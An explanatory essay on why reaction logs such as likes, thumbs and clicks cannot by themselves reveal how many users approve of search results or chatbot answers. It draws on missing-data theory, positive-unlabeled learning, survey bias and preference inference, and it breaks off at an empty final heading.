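# Can approval be separated from the propensity to react using behavioral data alone?

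## What does a reaction record, and what does silence hide?

Search engines, online shops and chatbots record what their users do, such as clicking a result, copying an answer, or pressing thumbs up or down. Operators treat these records as evidence of what people think, but the inference is shaky because most people who like what they get don't react. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, reads a clear and correct answer, and closes the window. The log contains a question, an answer and no reaction, just as it would if the answer had been useless and the user had given up.

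A search can end without a click because the results page already met the user's need. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls this good abandonment. The researchers sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs in three countries and judged, from the wording of each query, whether a results page could in principle have answered it. The share of abandoned queries that qualified ranged from 19% for Japanese searches on a PC to 55% for American searches on a phone. These figures are upper bounds, since the researchers could not know what the users had wanted or whether they got it.

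Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*. At Microsoft, where search results pages increasingly include the answer, trained judges watched recordings of whole sessions and marked each query as a success or a failure. They marked 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click as successes, and 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click as failures. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic, and the judges inferred success without asking the users. Still, searches without a click clearly include both successes and failures.

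Nearly all chatbot responses get no reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%.

### Approval, reaction and propensity

A person *approves* of an item if they would truthfully call it good when asked. Nobody observes approval directly, and it differs from correctness. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. We write a for the probability that a person approves, or a(x) for items with features x, such as topic, length and language.

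A *reaction* is a recorded act such as a like, a click, a copy, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Silence* is the absence of a reaction. The *reaction propensity* is the probability that a person reacts given what they think, written e₊ for people who approve and e₋ for people who disapprove.

A like button or a copy button is a *one-sided channel*, which records only positive reactions. To show up in it a person has to approve and then bother to act, so positive reactions arrive at the rate

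u = a·e₊

A pair of thumbs is a *two-sided channel*. It records positive reactions at the same rate u, and negative ones at the rate

d = (1−a)·e₋

Everyone else, a share 1−u−d, is silent.

Take a thousand readers of whom 800 approve. Let one approver in a hundred press thumbs-up, and eight disapprovers in a hundred press thumbs-down. The operator sees 8 thumbs up and 16 thumbs down, a score of 33%, for an answer that 80% of readers liked. Of the 976 silent readers, 792 approve. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the general rule:

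u/d = [a/(1−a)] · [e₊/e₋]

The recorded odds of approval are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of approvers' propensity to react to disapprovers' propensity to react. The recorded odds match the true odds only when approvers and disapprovers react equally often.

The one-sided equation is an idealization that assumes people who disapprove never leave a positive mark. Clicks fit it worst, because people click on a search result before they know whether it is any good. In the sample that Hwang and colleagues labeled, 82% of successful queries and 27% of unsuccessful ones had a click. If clicks were strictly one-sided, the second figure would be zero. Copying probably fits better, though someone may copy a bad answer to show a colleague what is wrong with it.

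People may also be silent because they never saw the item. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models the probability of a click as the probability that the user was exposed to an item times the probability that the item is relevant to them. This equation has the same form as u = a·e₊. Where users may overlook items, the propensities also have to account for that chance.

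In 2006 Yahoo asked listeners to its internet radio service how often they rated the songs they heard. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports the replies of 5,400 listeners. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. All of these listeners had already rated at least ten songs, so the levels are surely too high for the general public, but the lower propensity to rate neutral songs is more believable. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) describes the same pattern for feedback buttons in software. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes thumbs that users gave to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that notably good and notably bad conversations may be over-represented.

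It is harder to say whether satisfied or dissatisfied users react more. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, take it as given that dissatisfied chatbot users leave a thumbs rating more often, so e₋ exceeds e₊. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) found the reverse in customer-service sessions, using a model to predict each customer's satisfaction from the transcript. The predictions averaged 3.62 for the 537 sessions with a rating and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. The researchers could check the predictions only where a rating existed, so the second average is unverified. Still, the disagreement is enough to rule out a standard correction that always moves the score in the same direction.

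### What unlimited data would settle

A bigger log would not help, because reaction rates alone do not identify *a*. Econometricians distinguish between having too few observations and having the wrong kind, and they call the second problem a failure of *identification*. In rough terms, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls a quantity identified if we would know it once we knew the whole population the data come from. If two different values of the quantity would produce exactly the same data, no sample size can decide between them. Whether a quantity is identified always depends on a model, meaning the assumptions we are willing to make about how the data arise. Most of the literature on the problem consists of proposals for what to add to reaction rates.

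One useful outcome short of full identification is that the data may identify a quantity *up to scale*, meaning everything is known except one common multiplier. If every approval probability were half as large and every propensity twice as large, their products u would not change, so this ambiguity remains even after a researcher rules out every other kind. A researcher who knows approval up to scale might know that one answer pleases 1.5 times as many people as another, but not whether the figures are 90% and 60% or 45% and 30%.

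Or the data may *partially identify* a quantity, confining it to a range. Lewbel's example is a household budget. If a survey shows only that people spend an average of 30% of their money on food, the average share spent on clothing could be anything from zero to 70%. *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) likewise defines the permitted set as the values for which some account of the hidden facts reproduces all of the observed data. If the set contains only one value, the quantity is identified in the ordinary sense.

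How much of this matters depends on what the operator wants to know. Someone deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to keep needs the average approval rate, which is Morandi and Viswanathan's target. Someone deciding whether to show a particular answer, or to attach a warning to it, needs a(x) for that answer. Someone choosing which of two answers to put first needs only their order. Identification up to scale is enough for that, as *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes for search results, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking.

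The approval probability of every item is the most demanding target, and the other two can be calculated from it. Sorting the probabilities gives the ranking, and averaging them over the items people saw gives the overall rate. The ranking and the overall rate can't be calculated from each other. A company could poll a random sample of users and learn that 80% approve without learning which answers are bad, or it could rank its answers perfectly without knowing whether any of them are good.

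Ranking items by approval is the easiest target, but raw reaction counts can still put them in the wrong order. The order is right when e₊ is the same for every item. Suppose 90% of readers approve of a recipe and 2% of those press like, while 60% approve of a joke and 5% of those press like. Per thousand readers, the recipe gets 18 likes and the joke gets 30.

### Three vocabularies for one problem

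Three research traditions study this situation, and much of the difficulty in reading them together comes from their different names for the same things. Missing-data theory developed around surveys with unanswered questions. *Positive-unlabeled learning*, a branch of machine learning, trains a classifier on some known positives and a remainder of unknown status. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) surveys this work. Causal inference estimates the effect of a treatment when each patient either takes the drug or goes without, and nobody sees the other outcome.

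| Object | Missing-data theory | Positive-unlabeled learning | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person approves | Value that may be missing | Class, positive or negative | Potential outcome |
| What decides who reacts | Missing-data mechanism | Labeling mechanism | Assignment mechanism, or selection |
| Probability of reacting | Response probability | Propensity score (positives only) | Propensity score |
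| Average approval | Population mean | Class prior | Mean potential outcome |
| Reacting is pure chance | Missing completely at random | Selected completely at random (among positives) | Completely randomized experiment |
| Reacting depends only on recorded facts | Missing at random | Selected at random (among positives) | Ignorable assignment |
| Reacting depends on approval itself | Missing not at random | Built in, since negatives never get a label | Unmeasured confounding |

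The link between the first and last columns is well established. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) describes treatment assignment as a special case of a missing-data mechanism. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to movie ratings, where users largely decide which ratings the system receives. The fit is imperfect because causal inference compares two outcomes, and here there is only one, the person's verdict.

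"Propensity" is the term most likely to mislead because its meaning varies by field. In causal inference, a propensity score is usually the probability of treatment given recorded facts about the person. In positive-unlabeled learning, it is the probability that a positive example is labeled, which corresponds to e₊ at given features x. Both differ from the overall chance that a random user reacts, which mixes e₊ and e₋ in proportions that depend on the unknown a.

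The standard missing-data categories apply to a two-sided channel. If e₊ and e₋ are equal and the same for everyone, verdicts are missing completely at random, and the share of thumbs-up among all thumbs is an unbiased estimate of a. If they are equal to each other among items with the same recorded features but vary between kinds of item, verdicts are missing at random, and the operator can estimate approval within each kind and average the results. If they differ from each other even among items with the same recorded features, verdicts are missing not at random, and neither method works.

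A one-sided channel fits missing-data theory less neatly. Even in the most favorable case, where every approver is equally likely to press like, the data are not missing completely at random. That condition requires missingness to be unrelated to the missing value, and here every disapproval is missing because the channel cannot record one. Bekker and Davis make this point about their field's standard assumption, "selected completely at random", which takes its name from missing-data theory. They note that the analogy holds only within the population of positives.

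Strictly by definition, then, data from every one-sided channel are missing not at random. Usually with such data, an analyst doesn't know how missingness depends on the hidden value. Here half of that dependence is certain, because disapprovers never appear and every recorded reaction comes from someone who approves. The number of approvers who kept quiet remains unknown. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the resulting ambiguity, in which a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labeled explain an unlabeled example equally well.

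### Does the silent user have an opinion?

All of this assumes that the person who closed the window had a verdict, and that recording it would not have changed it. The verdict can still waver a little. Because *a* is a probability, it can describe a reader who would approve on some days and be indifferent on others.

Some evidence supports the premise. In the Yahoo study, listeners also rated randomly chosen songs on request, including some they had already rated unprompted. Marlin and colleagues compared about 1,700 such pairs of ratings and found that they agreed well, so asking does not seem to distort opinions that people already hold. But every pair involves a song the listener had once cared enough to rate, so the comparison doesn't cover the songs they let pass, which are the ones in question.

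Many silent users may have formed no judgment, and would make one up on the spot if prompted. In that case nothing is missing from the log, because there was never a value to record. Statisticians call a similar problem truncation by death, an idea that, as Ding and Li note, missing-data analysis took from causal inference. A patient who died in a trial has no quality of life a year later, so analysts shouldn't fill in a value. If approval is like that, "what share of users approved?" has no answer for the silent majority. An operator can still ask what share would say yes to a particular question, worded a particular way and asked at a particular moment. That question has an answer, but two differently worded prompts could yield different approval rates without either being wrong.

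## Why can reaction logs alone not reveal approval?

Even if every silent reader holds a settled opinion, an endless reaction log would not reveal how many of them approve. The proof uses only multiplication and division.

### One button

Readers press a like button at the rate u(x) = a(x)·e₊(x), the product of approval a(x) and the propensity to react e₊(x). If each reader gets one chance to react and readers act independently, we could learn u(x) exactly from an endless log but nothing more about approval, because the probability of any pattern of likes and silences depends only on u(x).

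We can replace true approval with any other function a′(x) that lies between u(x) and 1 if we set the propensity to u(x)/a′(x). This propensity is a valid probability because a′(x) is never smaller than u(x). The product of the two invented functions is still u(x), so a population with these rates would produce the same logs, with the same frequencies, as the real population. The log therefore cannot rule out any function between u(x) and 1.

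Suppose 5% of an answer's readers press the like button, so that u = 0.05. It could be that 10% of readers approve and 50% of those press it, that 50% approve and 10% of those press it, or that everyone approves and 5% press it. Each pair of rates multiplies to 0.05. The three cases differ only in the share of silent readers who approve, which is 5%, 47% and 100% respectively.

At the lowest possible value of a, everyone who approves reacts, so e₊ = 1 and a = 0.05. Software can arrive at this solution unintentionally. In their 2018 paper, Bekker and Davis train two models together, one for the probability that an example is positive and one for the probability that a positive example gets a label. They warn that a propensity model that always returns 1 fits the data perfectly if the other model just predicts the labels. Their algorithm therefore shrinks the estimated propensities at every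 round of training. This step assumes that some kinds of example are certain to be positive, an assumption that comes from the researchers rather than from the data.

The log determines neither the level of approval nor how items rank by it. Suppose a second answer gets likes from 2% of its readers. The first answer might please 10% of readers and the second 80%, or the other way round. A log from one button therefore doesn't even identify approval up to scale, because each item can have its own multiplier. Ranking by likes works when e₊ is the same for every item, but the log can neither confirm nor refute this, because setting e₊ to 1 for every item always fits, and so do unequal values.

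### Two buttons

A thumbs-down button adds a second equation, d = (1−a)·e₋, and a third unknown, e₋. Suppose 5% of readers press thumbs-up and 10% press thumbs-down. Then, for any a, the propensities must be e₊ = 0.05/a and e₋ = 0.10/(1−a). The first is at most 1 only if a is at least 0.05, and the second only if a is at most 0.90, so every value of a from 0.05 to 0.90 reproduces the log exactly.

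| Approval a | Approvers' propensity e₊ | Disapprovers' propensity e₋ | e₋ divided by e₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.056 | 1.00 | 18 |

The share of positive thumbs is one third, which matches the second row, where the two propensities are equal. Nothing in the log favors that row over the others. An operator may well find the last row hard to believe, since it has every disapprover pressing the button, but that judgment relies on knowledge of people from outside the log.

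The second button excludes approval rates above 90%, but the remaining range is still 85 percentage points wide, which equals the share of readers who stayed silent. At the 0.6% reaction rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, the range would be 99.4 points wide.

Sorting the answers by topic, length or language doesn't supply the missing equations, because each kind of answer adds only two equations for its own three unknowns. A hundred kinds give two hundred equations and three hundred unknowns. Any attempt to correct a chatbot's thumbs ratings faces this shortage.

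### More data and better fit

With a thousand readers, the operator knows u to within about 1.4 percentage points, and with a million, to within about 0.04 points. More readers make the ends of the range more precise, but the range stays 85 points wide.

The usual ways of choosing between models, comparing how well they fit the data or predict unseen data, don't work here either, because every row of the table predicts the same number of thumbs tomorrow. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model fitted to incomplete data in which the hidden values influence what goes missing, there is a companion model in which only recorded information influences what goes missing, and it fits the observed data exactly as well.

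In their proof, Molenberghs and colleagues build the companion from the fitted model. One part of the fitted model describes what the analyst can see, namely how often values go missing and how the recorded values are distributed. The other part describes the missing values, so the analyst can't check it against the data. They keep the first part unchanged and replace the second with what missing at random implies, which is roughly that missing values are distributed like the recorded values of otherwise similar cases.

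In the thumbs example, the companion to the row with a = 0.80 keeps the 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down rates and divides the silent readers in the same proportions as the people who reacted, one third approving and two thirds disapproving. This gives a = 0.33 and both propensities equal to 0.15. Every other row has the same companion. With only a like button, everyone who reacted approved, so the same method counts every silent reader as an approver. The companion then has a = 1.00 and e₊ = 0.05, which fits the data as well as any other account, although hardly anyone would believe it.

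So a good fit can't show whether silence is related to approval. An analyst can test the two possibilities against each other within a particular family of models, but the result is only as trustworthy as the choice of family.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Of the 2,074 respondents, about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked whether they favored independence, whether they would vote, or both. The researchers fitted nine models of who answers "don't know", and the estimated share of people who would turn out and vote yes ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the models fit the recorded answers perfectly but gave different estimates for the hidden ones. All four have the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gives 89.2%. The plebiscite's result was 88.5%.

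Molenberghs and colleagues take this as a reason to make missing at random the main route of analysis. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one survey and only the vote itself showed which estimate was close. A wrong assumption also could not have put the survey's estimate far off, since counting every "don't know" as a no gives 69% and counting them all as yes gives just over 90%. For an operator whose users are 99% silent, a wrong assumption could produce a much larger error.

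### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers can rarely measure how large the error gets, but they can for vaccination surveys because governments count the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 doses. The largest survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021, its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a wave, was off by 4.2 points.

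The two big surveys also reported very small margins of error, because the usual formula accounts for sample size but not for who chose to answer. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was less accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would have been.

They split the error into three factors:

error = (correlation between responding and being vaccinated) · √((N−n)/n) · (standard deviation of vaccination status)

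Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of responses. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no fact is at most 0.5. A correlation of roughly 0.01 between answering the survey and being vaccinated can therefore produce an error of 17 percentage points. Collecting more responses shrinks the middle factor, but the factor approaches zero only when nearly everyone has answered.

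Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation because they had the official count. Someone with only a reaction log has no count of approvals to compare it with, so they cannot calculate the correlation between reacting and approving.

Adjusting for respondents' recorded characteristics helped only partly. The Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, which explains some of its error. The Census Bureau weighted by both, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Political allegiance, which neither survey asked about, might account for some of the remaining error.

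The comparison has limits. The official count has delays and errors, though Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming it was off by 5% or 10%. Some respondents may have misreported their vaccination status, which is a different problem from selection. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

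Biased data can also put things in the wrong order. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccine uptake barely resembled the official one, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By May the correlation was 0.78. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the same survey's estimates in India averaged 37 points too high and were typically about as accurate as a random sample of two people. Estimates of change over time were less affected, as were estimates of the difference between women and men in the American data. That makes sense, because subtracting one biased figure from another cancels whatever bias they share. This cancellation would help someone comparing two chatbot answers only if their readers reacted in similar ways.

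The direction of the error can also change. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) examined answers from people aged 18 to 59 in 34 German surveys. Seven of the eight surveys that began by June 2021 underestimated vaccination, while 23 of the 26 that began later overestimated it. Raising the later estimates to correct for the early underestimation would have made most of them less accurate.

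### Preferences and the decisions they lead to

A similar result holds for behavior in general. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior. It usually assumes that they choose well apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what one could infer about people whose degree of rationality is unknown.

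Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. R and p together produce a policy, π = p(R), which is what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows the whole policy, every reward function is compatible with it, because for any R there is a planner that outputs π regardless of R.

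Someone who copies answer A and ignores answer B may prefer A and act on that preference. She may also prefer B but reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or have no preference and copy A out of habit. If each explanation fits everything else she would ever do, watching her for longer won't show which one is true.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior would not reliably identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few instructions to that policy program produces an absurd explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and follows fixed rules, or that her only wish is to do exactly what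 she does. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. The reversed explanation, in which she has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards, needs only two more minus signs than the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. They call this claim a conjecture. A true explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest program that produces the behavior, if wants and planning generate that behavior. The argument from minus signs is harder to answer. A strict preference for the shortest program might still pick the true explanation over its reverse, but the result would depend on a few symbols and on the programming language.

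Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal approval from reactions either. The simplest explanations of u = 0.05 are that everyone who approves reacts or that everyone approves, and each needs only one number. For a pair of thumbs, the simplest explanation is that the two propensities are equal, which makes the estimated approval rate the raw share of positive thumbs.

In both the theorem about missing data and the theorem about preferences, two hidden factors jointly produce what we observe, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Both theorems hold even with unlimited data. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that someone who knew the planner as well as the behavior could deduce the preferences. Likewise, for a like button, anyone who knows e₊ can compute a = u/e₊.

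Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that works against the person's wants, so behavior can't rule out any account of what the person wants. The equations for reactions, by contrast, assume that people who press thumbs-up approve. This rules out the possibility that they press it when they disapprove, so the data can narrow approval to a range.

They also differ in whether asking people would help. We defined approval as what a person would truthfully say if asked, so a random poll with honest answers and no refusals would measure the average. For Armstrong and Mindermann, an answer is more behavior to interpret. They note that people's accounts of their own values shift with even the order of the questions. Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting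 reasonably. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. Our definition makes an assumption of this kind when it equates approval with what a person would truthfully say.

The paper received mixed reviews at NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published it. One reviewer objected that it made strong claims without experiments, and that existing methods work well enough in practice even when they don't recover the true reward. Another thought the first theorem added little to earlier work on corrupted reward signals, and considered the argument about simplicity the real contribution.

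Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and asked how little they could assume and still get around it. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because someone who perfectly pursues a goal behaves the same as someone who perfectly avoids the opposite goal. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational, or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second option is like having asked every reader of a few answers for their verdict.

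They tested both on simulated agents that moved around a grid with built-in biases such as overconfidence and shortsightedness. Learning an agent's biases from data could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned the planner was imprecise, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact model of a rational planner did better, even when it was slightly wrong.

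## What does knowing the overall approval rate or reaction rate add?

No operator knows the propensity e₊ for each of thousands of items, but many could learn a single number, such as the average approval rate in a poll. That number is enough to separate approval from the propensity to react if people who approve are equally likely to react to every item.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) formalized this assumption and named it "selected completely at random". In our notation, e₊(x) = c for every item x, so an approver is equally likely to press like whether the answer is a bread recipe or a proof.

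The assumption is most plausible when a researcher draws the positive examples, for instance by sampling at random from a hospital's confirmed patients. With likes, users choose which items become positive examples. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lists liking items online among the cases where it expects the selection to be biased.

### From like rates to approval

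If the propensity is constant, the like rate is u(x) = a(x)·c, and therefore

a(x) = u(x)/c

Elkan and Noto remark that nobody had published this result before, although earlier papers had relied on the same assumption.

Suppose 9% of readers press like on a chatbot's travel tips and 3% press like on its poems. Whatever c is, three times as many readers approve of the travel tips as of the poems. The log now gives the ranking and ratios of the approval rates, so approval is identified up to scale. Since approval can't exceed 100%, c must be at least 0.09, so between 3% and 33% of readers approve of the poems.

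To fix the level, average both sides of the equation over all traffic. Writing ū for the average like rate and ā for the average approval rate, which is the class prior of positive-unlabeled learning, we get

ū = c·ā

The log gives the overall like rate ū, so knowing the overall approval rate ā is equivalent to knowing the reaction rate c. If travel tips and poems get equal traffic, ū is 6%. If a poll shows that 60% of readers approve overall, then c is 6% / 60% = 0.10, and approval is 90% for travel tips and 30% for poems. An operator who somehow knew that one approver in ten presses like could instead divide 6% by 0.10 to get the 60%.

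### Training a model on likes and silence

A real chatbot gives millions of different answers, so an operator would train a model to predict approval from their features. Training minimizes an average loss. Let ℓ₊ be the penalty for the model's prediction when the reader approves, and ℓ₋ the penalty when the reader disapproves. If the log contained every verdict, the average loss would be

L = ā·E₊[ℓ₊] + (1−ā)·E₋[ℓ₋]

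where E₊ is an average over approved cases and E₋ an average over disapproved ones. A log of likes contains no disapprovals, so the last term looks impossible to compute. But approved and disapproved cases together make up all the traffic, which means that

E[ℓ₋] = ā·E₊[ℓ₋] + (1−ā)·E₋[ℓ₋]

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

L = E[ℓ₋] + ā·E₊[ℓ₊ − ℓ₋]

The first term is an average over all traffic, whether or not anyone reacted. Estimating the second requires a random sample of approved cases, and the likes are such a sample if the propensity to react is constant. Only ā has to come from another source. The estimate of the loss is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples.

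Bekker and Davis show in their survey that reweighting the data is an equivalent method. If c = 0.10, each like represents ten approvers, nine of whom stayed silent. The method counts every silent reader as one disapproval. It counts each like as ten approvals and minus nine disapprovals, which cancels the disapprovals wrongly assigned to the nine silent approvers.

Negative weights make training unstable, especially when reactions are rare. At c = 0.005, each like counts as 200 approvals and minus 199 disapprovals, so a handful of likes can dominate the result. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that the estimated loss can turn negative, which is impossible for the true loss. A common remedy is to keep the estimate from going below zero, which stabilizes training but means the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

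### Estimating the constant from the log

An operator without a poll might try to find c from the log. Because u(x) = c·a(x), the highest like rate equals c times the highest approval rate. If every reader approves of a certain kind of item, the highest approval rate is 1 and the highest like rate is c. Researchers call such a group of items an *anchor set*. Bekker and Davis (2018) give the example of sorting web pages into commercial and other pages, where any page with a "buy" button must be commercial.

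Elkan and Noto considered estimating c as the highest predicted like rate but preferred the average predicted like rate among the liked items, because a maximum depends on a single noisy prediction. The average is correct only if the features separate approved from disapproved cases perfectly, so that every liked item is certain to please. In the example, three quarters of the likes go to travel tips, so the average is 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 3% = 7.5%. Setting c to 0.075 would mean that 120% of readers approve of the travel tips. The maximum, 9%, is closer to the true 10%, but it gives approval rates of 100% and 33% instead of the true 90% and 30%.

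Many estimators rely on a weaker condition called *irreducibility*. It requires that the disapproved cases, as a group, do not look like a mixture that contains a representative sample of approved cases. If they did, the features could not be used to tell whether that sample belonged with the approved or the disapproved cases. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) shows that the condition holds exactly when approval comes arbitrarily close to 100% for some items.

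Approved and disapproved cases can overlap everywhere and still satisfy irreducibility. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centers. If they are equally wide, then far enough out on one side nearly every case is positive, although no single case is certain. Yao, Liu and colleagues explain in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (2020) that under irreducibility alone, an estimator can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly as data is added, whereas the stronger condition of an anchor set guarantees a minimum speed.

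Both conditions fail if even the best-liked kind of item leaves some readers unhappy. In a marketing example from Zhu and colleagues, a company knows only a few facts about each customer, and no combination of them makes a purchase certain. Approval of a chatbot's answer probably works the same way, because it depends on what the reader already knew and wanted, and little of that is in the log.

When irreducibility fails, the standard estimators converge on the average approval rate, ā, divided by the highest approval rate for any kind of item. If the average is 60% and the highest is 80%, the estimate is 75%. In effect, the highest rate is scaled up to 100% and every other rate is inflated by the same factor. As long as the propensity is constant, the ranking is still correct and the estimated average is still an upper limit on the true one.

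The analyst can't tell from the log whether this has happened. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that if one average approval rate fits the data, so does every lower one, because the analyst can always move some approved cases into the unseen disapproved group. Yao and colleagues add that checking irreducibility would require a sample of disapproved cases, which the analyst doesn't have.

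### Doing without certain approval

Yao and colleagues tried to reduce the error by copying the unlabeled cases that most resemble the positive examples into the positive group, so that the enlarged group covers some cases that the remaining negatives don't. They prove that an ideal version of this regrouping shrinks the error when irreducibility fails. Zhu and colleagues object that the practical algorithm differs from the one in the proof, and that it underestimates the class prior when irreducibility holds.

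Zhu and colleagues instead add information. They prove that knowing the highest approval rate within some group of items is enough, and the group can be a single kind of item. In the chatbot example, if a poll of poem readers finds 30% approval, then c = 0.03/0.30 = 0.10, and the approval rate for travel tips follows. They tested this with four standard estimators in ten settings that violated irreducibility. The extra information reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 comparisons.

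*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) uses two features that are unrelated among the negatives, here the readers who disapprove. Suppose that among these readers, answer length is unrelated to the hour of the day. The two can still be correlated among all readers if approval is more common both for long answers and in the evening. The method subtracts an increasing multiple of the features' joint distribution among likes from their joint distribution in the whole log. When the multiple reaches the average approval rate, only disapprovers are left and the correlation disappears.

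The researchers also give a statistical test of whether the two features are unrelated. On four datasets that they altered to fit their assumption and violate irreducibility, their method's average errors ranged from 0.013 to 0.053, below those of three older methods. But suitable pairs of features may be hard to find. In real data on dry beans, the researchers found only two pairs for one choice of negative class and four for the other, and they used the true labels to find them.

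A thumbs-down button offers another way to fix the level, if the propensity to press it is constant as well. Since u/e₊ = a and d/e₋ = 1−a, every kind of item must satisfy

u/e₊ + d/e₋ = 1

If the propensities to react are the same for every kind of item, two kinds with different approval rates are enough to solve for both propensities. Suppose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are 4% and 2% for one kind and 2% and 6% for another. The only solution is e₊ = 0.05 and e₋ = 0.10, which gives approval rates of 80% and 40%. With three or more kinds, the operator can also test whether the propensities are constant by plotting the thumbs-down rate against the thumbs-up rate. If they are constant, the points must fall on a straight line, although a straight line doesn't prove that they are.

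### How accurate are the estimates?

Bekker and Davis (2018) compared nine estimators of the class prior on 11 datasets. They hid the true labels and revealed each positive with the same probability, so the propensity was constant across positives. They varied this probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| SAR-EM (Bekker and Davis's own) | 0.08 |
| TIcE | 0.09 |
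| KM2 | 0.10 |
| KM1 | 0.11 |
| AlphaMax | 0.12 |
| AlphaMax_N | 0.13 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.27 |
| PE | 0.29 |
| pen-L1 | 0.37 |

An error of 0.10 means, for example, estimating 70% approval when the true rate is 60%. The true class priors ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 but were mostly close to one half, so guessing 50% every time would also have given an average error of about 0.10. This comparison is a little unfair because the estimators had no information about that clustering, but it shows how imprecise the estimates are.

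Surprisingly, pen-L1 did worst in Bekker and Davis's comparison. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) explains that simpler matching methods, such as PE, overestimate the class prior when positives and negatives overlap. Researchers designed pen-L1 to remove that error, and the paper calls pen-L1's estimates robust across diverse datasets.

Reaction logs are a harder case than any of these datasets. The lowest labeling rate in the comparison was one positive in ten, and a chatbot whose users react to fewer than 1% of responses is likely to have a far lower rate. A poll of a few hundred randomly chosen users would be more accurate than any of the nine estimators if most of those users answered.

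### A correct average with a reversed ranking

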